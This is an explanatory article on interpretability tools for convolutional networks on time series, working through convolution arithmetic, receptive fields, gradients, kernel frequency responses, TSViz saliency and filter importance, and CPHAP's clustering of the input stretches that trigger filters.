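# Visual analytics for interpreting convolutional networks on time-series data

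## Convolutional networks on time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the torque on a motor shaft, the traffic through a router, or the voltage across a patient's chest. A convolutional neural network computes a prediction from such a list by sliding short rows of learned weights along it. Engineers use these networks to forecast the next value of a series or to classify whole series, for example as "normal" or "faulty". The predictions are often good, but even a small network has thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from them.

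Visual analytics combines computation with interactive display. Given a trained network, the software computes something about it, such as a score for each time step or a grouping of similar parts, and draws the result. An analyst can then select, filter and alter what is on the screen. *TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) presented an early tool of this kind for time series, when nearly all such work dealt with image networks. Readers need to know what the network computes to understand what such a tool draws, and a series of four numbers is enough to show most of that computation.

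### One filter, step by step

A convolution slides a kernel, which is a short list of weights, along a series. If the series is 2, 2, 5, 2 and the kernel is −1, 1, the convolution multiplies each of the first two values by its corresponding weight and adds the products. The kernel then moves one step to the right, and the calculation repeats.

| Values under the kernel | Calculation | Sum | After the ReLU |
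|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | (−1 × 2) + (1 × 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 5 | (−1 × 2) + (1 × 5) | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 2 | (−1 × 5) + (1 × 2) | −3 | 0 |

The last column comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Before applying the ReLU, the network adds a learned constant called the bias, which is 0 in this example. A kernel, its bias and the output they produce make up one filter, and the output series, here 0, 3, 0, is the filter's activation map. This filter detects upward jumps, giving 3 where the series rises by 3 and 0 where it falls by 3.

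Changing the weights changes what a kernel computes. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Hassan Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives the example of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, which computes a moving average. On the same four numbers, this kernel produces 3, 3, so the spike no longer appears. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so a jump at step 40 produces the same response as a jump at step 3. A dense layer has a separate weight for every time step, so it would have to learn to detect the jump again at every step.

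Most time series of practical interest record several variables at once, and each variable is an input channel. The kernel has one row of weights per channel. A kernel of width 3 over pressure, temperature and torque therefore has nine weights, and the filter adds all nine products into a single number. Because the filter still produces only one activation map, an analyst cannot tell from the map alone which variable caused a high value.

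### From filters to a prediction

Many networks shorten the activation maps with a pooling layer. Max-pooling of width 2 splits a map into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. If the example series has one more 2 at the end, the map becomes 0, 3, 0, 0 and pooling turns it into 3, 0. If the spike came one step earlier, the map would be 3, 0, 0, 0 and the pooled result would be the same. If it came one step later, the result would be 0, 3. Pooling therefore makes a network tolerant of small shifts, but only those that stay within a pair. Some architectures end by pooling over the entire length of the map, which leaves one number per filter and discards all information about position.

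When convolutional layers are stacked, each filter in the second layer takes all the activation maps of the first layer as input, with one row of weights for each map. It can combine a map for jumps up and a map for jumps down, for instance, into a detector for narrow spikes. Second-layer kernels are harder to interpret from a plot than first-layer kernels. A first-layer kernel can be plotted as a small piece of curve because its weights apply directly to signals such as pressure or torque. The weights of a second-layer kernel apply to the outputs of other filters, so a plot of them does not resemble any piece of a signal.

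At the end stands a dense layer, which multiplies every value it receives by a weight of its own and adds up the products. With weights 0.5, 2 and 1 on the activation map 0, 3, 0, the total is 6. What happens next depends on the task:

- In forecasting, 6 is the answer, the network's estimate of the next value of the series. Training makes the squared difference between estimate and truth small.
- In classification, the network converts the total into a probability. For two classes the usual conversion is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns 6 into about 0.998; for more classes the dense layer has one total per class, and a function called softmax scales them so that they add up to 1. Training penalises low probability on the correct class.

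Classifiers and forecasters also have to be inspected differently. A classifier has a decision boundary, so an analyst can ask what change in the input would have led to a different class. When inspecting a forecaster, which has no such boundary, the analyst has to decide how large a change in the forecast counts as interesting.

### How much of the series one value depends on

The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the stretch of input that can affect it. In the first layer, its length equals the kernel width. If the first two layers both have kernels of width 3, each second-layer value depends on three neighbouring first-layer values, whose overlapping windows cover 5 time steps. When the kernels move one step at a time, the length of the receptive field is 1 plus the sum of each layer's kernel width minus 1, which here is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

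Pooling widens the receptive field further. In *Automatic Building Extraction in Aerial Scenes Using Convolutional Networks*, Yuan (2016) calculates the field for a one-dimensional network with a convolution of width 3, pooling of width 2 and another convolution of width 3. He counts backwards from a single output value. The last convolution needs 3 values, pooling doubles these to 6, and the first convolution adds 2 at the border, so the field is 8 steps.

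Counting forwards gives the same answer. Each layer adds its width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. The stride is the number of steps a kernel or pooling window moves at a time. Designers use this calculation to set how much context a network has. In *Neonatal seizure detection from raw multi-channel EEG using a fully convolutional architecture* (2021), the pooling stride and the number of blocks determine how much of a brain recording each final value covers. *InceptionTime* (2019) describes a classifier with long kernels and argues that long patterns in long series require large receptive fields.

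An interactive tool needs the location of the receptive field as well as its size to highlight the right part of the series when someone clicks on a value in a deep layer. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) contains formulas for both ends of the field. In Yuan's small network, without padding, value *j* in the last map depends on steps 2*j* to 2*j* + 7, counting from 0.

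*Size Matters* (2021) treats the highlighted stretch as an upper bound, since a layer cannot detect a pattern larger than its receptive field. The steps within the field do not all influence the output equally. In the network with two layers of width 3, the middle one of the 5 steps reaches the output by three routes, its neighbours by two each, and the outermost steps by one each. If all the weights were equal, the middle step would count three times as much as an outermost one. Work on image networks found the same tendency, and *Optimizing Medication Decisions for Patients with Atrial Fibrillation through Path Development Network* (2024) applies it to medical series, stating that the effective field is smaller than the theoretical one and sits near its centre.

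On short series, the receptive field can also become uninformative because it covers the whole input. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) adapted AlexNet, an image network, to one dimension and trained it on several datasets, one of which has series of only 50 steps. The first layer has kernels of width 11 and stride 4, followed by pooling of width 3 and stride 2, then kernels of width 5. The receptive field in the second convolutional layer is therefore 11 + (2 × 4) + (4 × 8) = 51 steps. A single value there can depend on the whole series, so highlighting its receptive field would highlight every step.

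### The gradient

Most tools compute a gradient to find which parts of the receptive field matter for a given input. The gradient of an output with respect to some quantity is how much the output would change per unit change in that quantity, for a very small change with everything else held fixed. Training also uses gradients. It takes the gradient of the prediction error with respect to each weight and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For inspection, the software freezes the weights and takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input series or a filter's activation map. Either way, it uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backwards.

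The small example has an output of 6 before any conversion to a probability. The gradient of this output with respect to the three values of the activation map is the dense weights, 0.5, 2 and 1. To reach the input, the gradient passes back through the ReLU, which multiplies it by 1 where the ReLU's own input was above 0 and by 0 elsewhere. The three sums were 0, 3 and −3, so only the middle gradient remains. The middle sum was the third value of the series minus the second, so the gradient with respect to the series 2, 2, 5, 2 is 0, −2, 2, 0. As a check, raising the 5 to 5.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.2. A max-pooling layer similarly passes the gradient only to the position that held the maximum.

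The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. The last value of the series has gradient 0, so changing it slightly does not affect the output. But raising it from 2 to 7 makes the third sum positive, so the ReLU passes that sum on and the output rises to 8. A zero gradient therefore shows only that small changes to a value have no effect at this point, and the network may still use that value.

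### Why methods from image networks transfer poorly

Image networks use the same arithmetic as above, but with kernels that have width and height. Siddiqui and colleagues remark that most ideas for visualising image networks apply equally well to time series. The results are harder to interpret for time series, however. When an image tool displays a patch that activates a filter, the viewer may recognise an eye or a wheel and infer a meaning that the tool did not compute. Viewers can seldom identify a wiggle in a torque signal this way, since it may be a gear change, a loose sensor, or nothing in particular.

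*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, a survey by Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), also contrasts photographs and text, which people understand at first sight, with signals plotted over time, which take expert knowledge or additional methods to understand. Rojat and colleagues suspect that judging explanations by eye is therefore less useful for time series than for images. Three years after TSViz, the same team repeated the point in *TSInsight* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2021), saying that so few researchers had tried to explain time-series models because the data are unintuitive.

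The claim is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. Rojat and colleagues cite the TSViz paper for it, but that paper takes it as a premise and reports no experiment in which people interpret both kinds of data. Whether the claim holds probably also depends a good deal on the series and the reader. A cardiologist can read an electrocardiogram about as easily as other people read photographs, but hardly anyone has comparable practice with the first-order derivative of internet traffic.

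Detailed labels are also scarce. Image researchers have collections in which people outlined objects and their parts, so they can test whether a filter that seems to detect wheels does respond to wheels. In standard time-series classification, one label covers the whole sequence and doesn't show which part of the sequence it is based on. Finer labels are slow to produce. Ismail Fawaz discusses systems that rate surgeons' skill from the recorded movements of a surgical robot. Earlier systems required people to cut each recording into individual gestures first, and annotators disagree about where one gesture ends and the next begins. A later thesis from the same university, by Ali Ismail Fawaz (2024), *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion*, treats even whole-series labels as a bottleneck and looks for ways to train with few of them. An analyst who thinks that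 a filter detects the onset of a fault, for example, often has no independent list of fault onsets to compare it with.

### What an analyst wants from the display

According to Rojat and colleagues, explanations are especially valuable when the user disagrees with the prediction. By looking into the disagreement, the user either finds a failure of the system or learns something from it. When debugging, the user might find that a fault detector relies on the brief glitch a sensor produces on restart, which works well only until someone replaces the sensor. In cases of discovery, the network has picked up a regularity that the expert did not know about. Hassan Ismail Fawaz had a similar use in mind for surgical training, where highlighting the part of an exercise that drove the rating could give trainees more useful feedback than a score alone.

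Another aim is trust, which Rojat and colleagues define as confidence that a model will act as intended when it faces a given problem. In medicine, finance and driving, people mostly ask for trust. It is the hardest of these aims to assess, because a convincing picture can raise confidence whether or not it reflects what the network computes. A wrong picture is often easier to detect in debugging, because the repair it suggests fails.

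Interaction serves all of these aims by letting an analyst test an idea about the network at once. The workflow in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) goes from an overview of the whole dataset down to a single series, which the user can edit to see whether the prediction changes. Such designs are still uncommon. Rojat and colleagues found that most explanation methods for time series were aimed at developers and neglected how other people would receive the results. According to *INSIGHTS* (2026), explanation methods that work with any kind of time-series predictor also remain scarce.

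### The two TSViz networks

Siddiqui and colleagues demonstrated their tool on two small networks, one for each of the tasks described above.

| | Forecaster | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internet Traffic Dataset (the B5M series) | 60,000 synthetic sequences, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| Input | 50 time steps, 2 input channels: the traffic and its first-order derivative | 50 time steps, 3 input channels: pressure, temperature and torque |
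| Layers | 3 convolutional, 2 max-pooling, 1 dense | 3 convolutional with 16, 32 and 64 filters, 1 dense |
| Output | The next traffic value | The probability that the sequence contains an anomaly |
| Training error | Mean squared error | Binary cross-entropy |

The forecaster's second channel is the derivative of the traffic series, meaning its change from step to step. The kernel −1, 1 computes this from the traffic itself, so the channel adds almost no new information, yet Siddiqui and colleagues report that it improved the forecasts. The channel also complicates inspection. In real data the two channels always agree, but the network treats them as separate inputs, as do methods that alter an input by following gradients. Such a method can produce an input whose second channel is not the derivative of the first, which could never occur in real traffic data.

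The researchers generated the data for the anomaly detector themselves. They inserted point anomalies, which are sudden deviations at single time steps, at random places in every channel except pressure, and labelled each sequence containing one as anomalous. We therefore know in part which variables the detector should rely on, which is rarely the case with recordings from real machines. If a display shows the detector relying heavily on pressure, there is reason to suspect either the display or the network. This knowledge is only partial because the paper does not describe how the three variables relate. If normal temperature moves with normal pressure, a network could sensibly use pressure as a reference for what the temperature should be.

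The example is also a favorable one, since a lone spike is about the easiest pattern to spot in a plotted series. A visualization that explains this detector well may do much worse on a network whose evidence lies in a slow drift or in the timing between two channels. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the detector's settings by best guess, without tuning, saying they cared about interpretability and not performance. Their description of the architectures omits the kernel widths for both networks, so a reader can't calculate the receptive fields. If all kernels had width 3, a value in the detector's last convolutional layer would depend on 7 of the 50 steps. In the forecaster, with pooling of width 2 after each of the first two convolutions, such a value would depend on 18 steps.

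Mercier and colleagues later included the anomaly data in their comparison of attribution methods because, unlike in their other datasets, changing a single point can overturn the whole prediction. They list 35,000 training and 15,000 test sequences, so their figures and those for TSViz come from different splits as well as different networks.

Even the anomaly detector, the smaller of these architectures, produces 16 + 32 + 64 = 112 activation maps to inspect for every input sequence.

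## Displaying filters and the patterns that trigger them

Each of those 112 maps belongs to one filter. Analysts usually show what a filter does in one of three ways. They can plot the weights of its kernel without any data, plot its activation map alongside a single input series, or search a whole dataset of real series for the stretches that trigger it most strongly.

### The weights of a first-layer kernel

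Cui, Chen and Chen (2016), in *Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, examined one learned filter in detail. The filter has width 15 and comes from a network they trained on GunPoint, a benchmark dataset of hand movements in which actors either draw a gun or point a finger. They concede that its plotted weights may look random, but the filter made more sense once they ran it over three series from the dataset. Each series rises, stays level for a while and falls again, and the filter's output dips at the rise and peaks at the fall. Max-pooling then keeps only the peak, which was higher for the two series from one class than for the series from the other. The length of the level part varies but does not affect the maximum.

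When Cui and colleagues did the same for every training series, a threshold of about 0.25 on the pooled value nearly separated the two classes. They call the accuracy very high but give no figure, and they don't show any test series or the network's other filters. The example shows that a learned filter can be this simple, but not how often that happens. It is also weak evidence for plotting weights, since the explanation came from the filter's output.

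Anyone who reads a plotted kernel in the wrong direction can mistake a detector of rises for a detector of falls. Mathematical convolution reverses the kernel before sliding it along the series. Most neural-network software skips the reversal and computes a cross-correlation, as *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) points out. Cui and colleagues define their filters with the reversal, so their kernel 1, −1 responds to rises, as −1, 1 does in software that skips it.

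It is also tempting to treat the plotted kernel as a template, meaning the shape that triggers the filter. Cui and colleagues derive the relation between the two ideas:

squared distance = (sum of squared inputs) + (sum of squared weights) − 2 × response

The response is the sum of the products of the kernel weights and the input values, before the bias and the ReLU. A large response can come from a large signal that only slightly resembles the plotted weights. If all stretches of input had the same sum of squares, the largest response would go to the stretch most like the kernel, but real stretches differ in size. For example, the kernel −1, 1 gives a response of 2 to the input −1, 1, which matches it exactly, and a response of 3 to the input 2, 5, whose squared distance from the kernel is 25.

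*New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025) addresses this problem by changing the network. It describes EEG-CosNet, a small network for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG-CosNet replaces the sum of products with cosine similarity, which divides out the size of both input and kernel. In the example above, the exact match now scores 1 and the pair 2, 5 scores about 0.39, so the plotted kernel is a template. The network also ignores the sign of the match, so an upside-down copy scores the same. However, the researchers trained EEG-CosNet to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger network, so its filters, though easy to read, need not correspond to anything inside that larger network.

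### Frequency responses

Signal engineers have long used kernels of this kind, which they call finite impulse response (FIR) filters. They usually describe a filter by its frequency response, which is how much it strengthens or weakens waves of each frequency. A sine wave keeps its frequency when it passes through the filter, and the ratio of its output height to its input height is the response at that frequency. *Frequency-Domain Fusing Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) measures the frequency response on a network for machine vibration by feeding in a series of sine waves. A Fourier transform of the weights gives the same result without any input.

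The kernel −1, 1 turns a constant series into zeros and the fastest possible alternation, 1, −1, 1, −1, into −2, 2, −2, so its response rises from 0 at the lowest frequency to 2 at the highest. The moving average ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ does roughly the opposite, with a response of 1 to a constant series and ⅓ to the fastest alternation. Between those two frequencies, it cancels any wave that repeats every three steps.

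This view helps most when readers already know what the frequencies mean, as they do in vibration, sound and EEG. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (2017) plots the 16 first-layer kernels of a network for vibration signals both as curves over time and as frequency responses. The curves vary widely, and only two look like sine waves. The frequency responses are more alike. All the kernels respond most strongly to low and middle frequencies, and most respond mainly to one or two. In speech recognition, *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) found that first-layer filters had become band-pass filters, which each let through one range of frequencies. Together they resembled the Gammatone filterbank, a standard model of how the inner ear splits up sound.

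The usual frequency-response plot shows only magnitude, so it leaves out timing and sign. The kernels [1, −1] and [−1, 1] have identical magnitude curves, but after the ReLU the first responds only to falls and the second only to rises. A Bode plot shows the difference by adding a second curve for the phase shift at each frequency, but it is harder to read.

The width of the kernel also limits how sharply a filter can select frequencies. Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025), in *xEEGNet*, studied ShallowNet, a network for EEG whose 40 first-layer kernels have width 25, on recordings with 125 samples per second. They use a rule of thumb from signal processing to estimate the width needed to cut unwanted frequencies to a tenth of their amplitude:

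width ≈ (20 / 22) × (samples per second / width of the transition in hertz)

For a transition of 1 hertz (Hz), the rule gives a kernel width of about 114. For a kernel of width 25, it gives a transition of about 4.5 Hz, which is wider than the alpha band, the brain rhythm between 8 and 12 Hz. A ShallowNet kernel therefore could not isolate that rhythm, however long the network trained.

Zanola and colleagues then compared the trained kernels with their random starting values and found that the weights had barely changed. The frequency responses came almost entirely from the initialisation, although ShallowNet had the highest median accuracy of all the variants they tried. Their very small learning rate and early stopping may partly explain this. *Signal Status Recognition Based on 1DCNN and Its Feature Extraction Mechanism Analysis* (2019) reports the opposite for a network with three first-layer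 kernels, whose outputs narrowed to the main frequencies of the signal during training. A plot of trained kernels alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it should appear beside a plot of the same kernels before training.

The same caution applies to filters that start from sensible settings. *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks* (2019) reports that most first-layer kernels of a heart-sound network blocked frequencies above 400 Hz, but most of its filterbanks had started from hand-designed coefficients. *PG-MCTFormer* (2026) uses Sinc filters, which a formula generates from a lower and an upper cutoff frequency. After training, the filters still lay around the brain rhythms they were designed for. A Sinc filter is a band-pass filter by construction, so the clean shapes in the plots are not evidence of what the network learned.

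When a network has many filters, researchers often merge their response curves into one. For a network trained on marmoset calls, *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis* (2025) scales the responses of 128 filters to the same overall size and adds them up. The total emphasises frequencies from 4 to 5 kHz upwards, and the region around 10 kHz when the recordings extend that far. This agrees with where most marmoset calls lie. *TFN* (2022) averages the responses of a fault-diagnosis layer and interprets the result as the network's attention to each frequency. I think this interpretation goes too far only if "attention" means more than which frequencies get through the layer.

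 The merged curve shows which frequencies pass the first layer. Every filter counts equally in it, including any whose output the later layers ignore.

The order of the filters in a plot also matters. Filters normally have no meaningful order, so the speech researchers sorted theirs by peak frequency to make the plot readable. In their own architecture, however, sorting hid a pattern that the unsorted plot showed, in which runs of neighbouring filters had steadily rising or falling frequencies. The next layer uses 3 × 3 kernels that cover adjacent filters, and it probably benefits from having related frequencies side by side.

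A frequency response also does not show which input channel supplied the useful signal. *Architecture-data matching for EEG-EMG decoding* (2026) examines a network that receives both brain signals (EEG) and recordings of muscles' electrical activity (EMG). The network's first-layer filters had orderly responses, with most energy in the beta and high gamma bands, whose names come from brain research. But when the researchers removed one type of signal at a time, they found that the useful information was mainly in the muscle channels. They call the filter plots a sanity check and base their causal claims on the removal test.

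### Weights in deeper layers

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) shows kernels from every layer as small square images called Gramian angular summation fields. The method rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and takes the inverse cosine of each to get an angle. The cell in row *i* and column *j* shows the cosine of the sum of angles *i* and *j*. For a kernel with weights −1 and 1, the rescaled weights are 0 and 1, the angles are 90° and 0°, and the four cells are −1, 0, 0 and 1.

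The picture displays every pair of weights at once, but the rescaling discards important information. The kernel 3, 4 also becomes 0, 1 and so produces the same picture, although it computes something close to a moving sum and barely reacts to jumps. The square picture also adds no information to the rescaled row of weights.

Wang and colleagues compared these pictures by eye for networks trained on the benchmark dataset Adiac. They concluded that filters in deeper layers resemble those in the layers before them, and that local patterns are "seemingly homogeneous" across layers. Their fully convolutional network has three layers, with 128, 256 and 128 filters and kernels of width 8, 5 and 3. Each second-layer filter therefore has 128 rows of five weights, and a single small picture can show only one row or some combination of rows. Even identical rows from different layers would not detect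 the same pattern, because only first-layer weights apply directly to the signal.

Without the ReLU, analysts could translate the weights of deep layers into weights on the input. Applying the kernel −1, 1 twice is the same as applying the kernel 1, −2, 1 once. On the series 2, 2, 5, 2, both give 3, −6. With a ReLU after the first step, the result is 3, −3, and no fixed kernel reproduces the two-step calculation on every input, because the effect of the ReLU depends on which values are negative.

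Some designs keep the second layer readable by limiting what it combines. In ShallowNet, each second-layer filter has 760 weights, one for every combination of 40 first-layer filters and 19 electrodes. Zanola and colleagues replaced the first layer with seven fixed filters, one per EEG frequency band, and gave each its own second-layer filter with just 19 weights, which can be drawn as a scalp map for that band. Their network, xEEGNet, has 168 trainable weights, about 200 times fewer than ShallowNet. Its median accuracy in distinguishing between two forms of dementia and healthy controls was 1.5% lower, but neither network does this task well. With three classes, xEEGNet's median accuracy was 53.7%, and its accuracy ranged from 34.4% to 74.5% depending on how the researchers divided the patients.

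One can study a filter in an existing deep network by measuring its behaviour instead of reading its weights. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) does this for a WaveNet whose kernels have only two weights each, applied to time steps that are further apart in deeper layers. Plotting two weights reveals very little, so the study feeds random noise into the network and computes the spectrum of each filter's output. Early filters let through a broad range of frequencies, while deeper ones favoured particular frequencies, mostly below 20 Hz. Because the input passes through nonlinear steps before it reaches a deep filter, that filter may respond differently to real brain signals than to noise.

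### Activation maps over the input

In TSViz, Siddiqui and colleagues draw each filter's output instead of its kernel. The display for the third layer of the traffic forecaster is a panel of small curves, one per filter. The tool can colour the curves by saliency and add a score for filter importance.

Drawing such a curve over the input requires choosing a position in time for each value. A first-layer value computed from steps 2 and 3 can go at step 2, at step 3 or between them, and in a deep layer the choice can move a peak by the length of the receptive field. Pooling also shortens the map, so the software has to stretch it to the length of the input. In the vibration network described earlier, the first layer turns 2,048 time steps into 128 values per filter, one for every 16 steps. A smooth line through the stretched map suggests more precision in time than the network retains.

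The heights of different maps are not directly comparable. Doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles its map, and halving the next layer's weights on that map leaves every prediction unchanged. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions with maps of very different heights. Scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 removes these differences, but it also makes a filter whose output hardly varies appear to vary as much as any other.

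When a signal is noisy, the map may be no easier to read than the input. *Diamond Grinding Wheel Condition Monitoring Based on Acoustic Emission Signals* (2021) plots the outputs of two first-layer filters for sound waves that a grinding wheel emits. Both outputs look as random as the original recording, and only their spectra show how they differ. The researchers compared spectra from different stages of wear and saw the clearest changes between 150 and 250 kHz.

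Analysts can also compare activation maps with quantities that experts already use. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) records activations after the pooling layer and compares them with the signal's power in five bands between 8 and 32 Hz. This gives analysts an independent description of the signal, which is otherwise scarce for time series. But the comparison can only find features that someone thought to include, and power computed over a whole recording contains no information about timing.

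### Collecting the stretches that trigger a filter

One activation map shows what a filter did on one series. To find out what usually triggers it, Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, search the whole training set. Their method is called CPHAP, for "clustered pattern of highly activated period", and works on one layer at a time:

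1. Run all training series through the network and collect every activation value of each filter. Set a threshold for each filter so that 5% of its values lie above it.
2. In each series, mark the positions in the activation map that exceed the threshold.
3. Trace each marked position back to its receptive field and cut out that stretch of the input.
4. Pool the stretches from all filters in the layer and group them with a self-organising map. This is a grid of 8 × 8 curves that start out random. For each stretch, the algorithm finds the most similar curve and moves it, along with its neighbours on the grid, towards the stretch. In the end there are 64 groups, and adjacent groups have similar shapes.
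5. For each group, compute the mean and the variance at every time step.

To explain a new series, the software finds the stretches that activate a filter above its threshold and assigns each one to its group. It then draws the group's mean over the input, with a shaded band showing the variance.

Cho and colleagues also tried k-means, Gaussian mixtures and k-shape, a clustering method made for time series. After looking at the plots, they preferred the self-organising map because its group means seemed to represent their members well and its grid shows which groups are related. One second-layer filter had stretches in eight groups close together on the grid, which suggests that it responds to similar shapes.

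Their main example is a network that recognises gestures from accelerometer readings, with 98.2% test accuracy on series of 945 steps. One filter responded mostly to a W shape common in one class, and another to a convex bump common in a different class. The researchers infer that such filters play a major part in recognising those classes. But they linked filters to classes by multiplying a table of shape counts per filter by a table of shape counts per class, and neither table includes the weights that connect the filters to the output. A filter can respond to a shape typical of a class even if the network doesn't use that response.

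In a deeper network with nine convolutional layers, the patterns went from short dips and sharp rises in the early layers to slow trends in the late ones. This is partly a result of the method, because the receptive field grows from 15 steps in the first layer to 91 in the ninth, so only late layers can have long patterns. In the gesture network, if the pooling windows do not overlap, the receptive field is 102 steps in the second layer and 542 in the third, so a "triggering stretch" from the third layer is more than half the gesture.

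### Testing the stretches by changing everything else

If CPHAP correctly finds the stretches that activate a filter, altering the rest of the series should change the filter's activations relatively little. Cho and colleagues tested this on the gesture data by keeping the stretches CPHAP found for a filter and altering between 20% and 100% of the remaining time steps. They replaced these time steps with Gaussian noise, reversed their sign or set them to zero, then added up the absolute changes in the filter's activations.

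For comparison, they kept the same number of time steps chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The table shows how much less activations changed with CPHAP than with LRP, as a percentage.

| Share of remaining steps altered | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
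| Gaussian noise | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Reversed sign | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The advantage is small but steady under Gaussian noise, at about 5%. It disappears under zeroing once more than half of the remaining steps change. Outside the Gaussian row and the 20% column, the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which are about 2 to 4 percentage points.

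The comparison is also biased towards CPHAP. If the test kept every stretch that CPHAP found, it kept the whole receptive field of each of the top 5% of activations, so those activations could not change. LRP doesn't guarantee this because it selects scattered time steps. CPHAP's lead was therefore to be expected, and is only weak evidence that the shapes in those stretches trigger the filter.

The researchers also tested a baseline that protected no time steps. CPHAP reduced the change in activations by 10% to 21% relative to this baseline. Since the top values were fixed, the remaining change, roughly 80% to 90%, must have come from activations below the threshold, which CPHAP never displays.

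### What the average and the threshold leave out

The test applies to individual stretches, but the analyst sees the average of a group, which can have a shape that none of its members has. For example, if a group contains the stretches 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 3, 0, their mean is 0, 1.5, 1.5, 0, which is a low, broad bump instead of a sharp spike. The filter with kernel −1, 1 gives a peak of 3 on either stretch but only 1.5 on the mean, so the displayed pattern might not exceed the filter's threshold. Feeding each mean back into the network would check this, but Cho and colleagues do not report doing so. This blurring may also explain some of the smooth trends in late layers, where long stretches leave more room for misalignment.

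The variance band gives some warning, since in the example it is wide at the second and third steps and zero elsewhere. However, it treats each step separately, so it would look the same if half the stretches had spikes at both steps and the other half had none. Cho and colleagues call the band "uncertainty", but it measures how much the members of a group differ. A narrow band does not make it more certain that the filter detects the drawn shape. The band was useful on test data, where stretches that fitted their group badly tended to deviate at the steps where it was wide.

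Step 4 causes another problem because the groups combine stretches from every filter in the layer, so the mean drawn for one filter includes stretches that triggered others. Two filters can have the same picture even if they respond to different details in it. If the clustering uses raw values, as it appears to in the algorithm, a jump from 2 to 5 and a jump from 12 to 15 can end up in different groups, although the kernel (−1, 1) gives 3 for both.

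A year later the same team replaced the averages with real examples. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes*, select real stretches whose distribution matches that of the whole collection as closely as possible. They measure similarity by the network's activations at each position. Using raw values instead more often selected a pattern and a shifted copy of it as two separate prototypes. Chang (2024), in *Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, writes that the members of each group should share a coherent pattern and that good prototypes should differ from one another. A real stretch shows a shape that occurred in the data, but the analyst still has to work out which part of it mattered to the filter.

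Both versions start from the positions where a filter activates most strongly, but taking a fixed top 5% suits some filters better than others. The top values describe a filter well if it outputs zero almost everywhere and fires on rare spikes. But the display will make a filter whose output hardly varies look just as selective, because it also has a top 5%.

How much the values below the top 5% matter depends on how the network uses them. Max-pooling over the whole map passes on only the largest value, so the top 5% contains everything that later layers receive. Averaging over the map counts every position equally. If 5% of a filter's values are 10, another 40% are 2 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and more than half of it comes from values below the threshold. A low activation can also be evidence for a class. If the dense layer gives a filter a negative weight for the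 class "faulty", the score for "faulty" is higher when the filter's activation is low, and a collection of stretches that trigger the filter contains no examples of this.

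## Scoring time steps and filters

An analyst can know what triggers a filter without knowing whether the prediction depends on that filter. TSViz therefore uses gradients to score each input value and each filter.

### The two TSViz scores

To score the input, Siddiqui and colleagues take the gradient of the output with respect to every input value and drop the sign:

saliency of *x*ₜ = |∂output / ∂*x*ₜ|

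In the worked example, with the series 2, 2, 5, 2, the kernel −1, 1 and the dense weights 0.5, 2 and 1, the gradient was 0, −2, 2, 0. The saliency map takes the absolute values, 0, 2, 2, 0. The software rescales them to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest score and dividing by the range, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0.

Without the sign, the second and third steps look alike, even though raising the 2 lowers the output and raising the 5 raises it. The rescaling also makes a nearly flat saliency map look as varied as any other, as it does with activation maps.

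TSViz also computes a saliency map for each filter, using the filter's response in place of the output. This response is an activation map with many values, and the published formula doesn't specify how to combine them into one number. TensorFlow, the software library behind TSViz, adds them up by default, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, on the series 1, 2, 3, 4, the kernel −1, 1 gives the activation map 1, 1, 1, whose sum is the last input value minus the first. The saliency map is therefore 1, 0, 0, 1, so the two middle steps score 0 even though each affects two of the three activation values.

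Filter importance works in the other direction, from the filter to the output. It adds up the absolute gradients over all positions *i* of the filter's activation map *a*:

importance = Σᵢ |∂output / ∂*a*ᵢ|

In the example, this is 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5. Siddiqui and colleagues' printed equation has an extra factor, the derivative of the ReLU, which is 0 wherever the map is 0. With that factor, only the middle position counts and the importance is 2. A filter that outputs zeros for the whole series then scores 0, whatever weights follow it. This fits their observation that most filters contributed nothing to a given prediction, and that which filters these were changed from one input to another.

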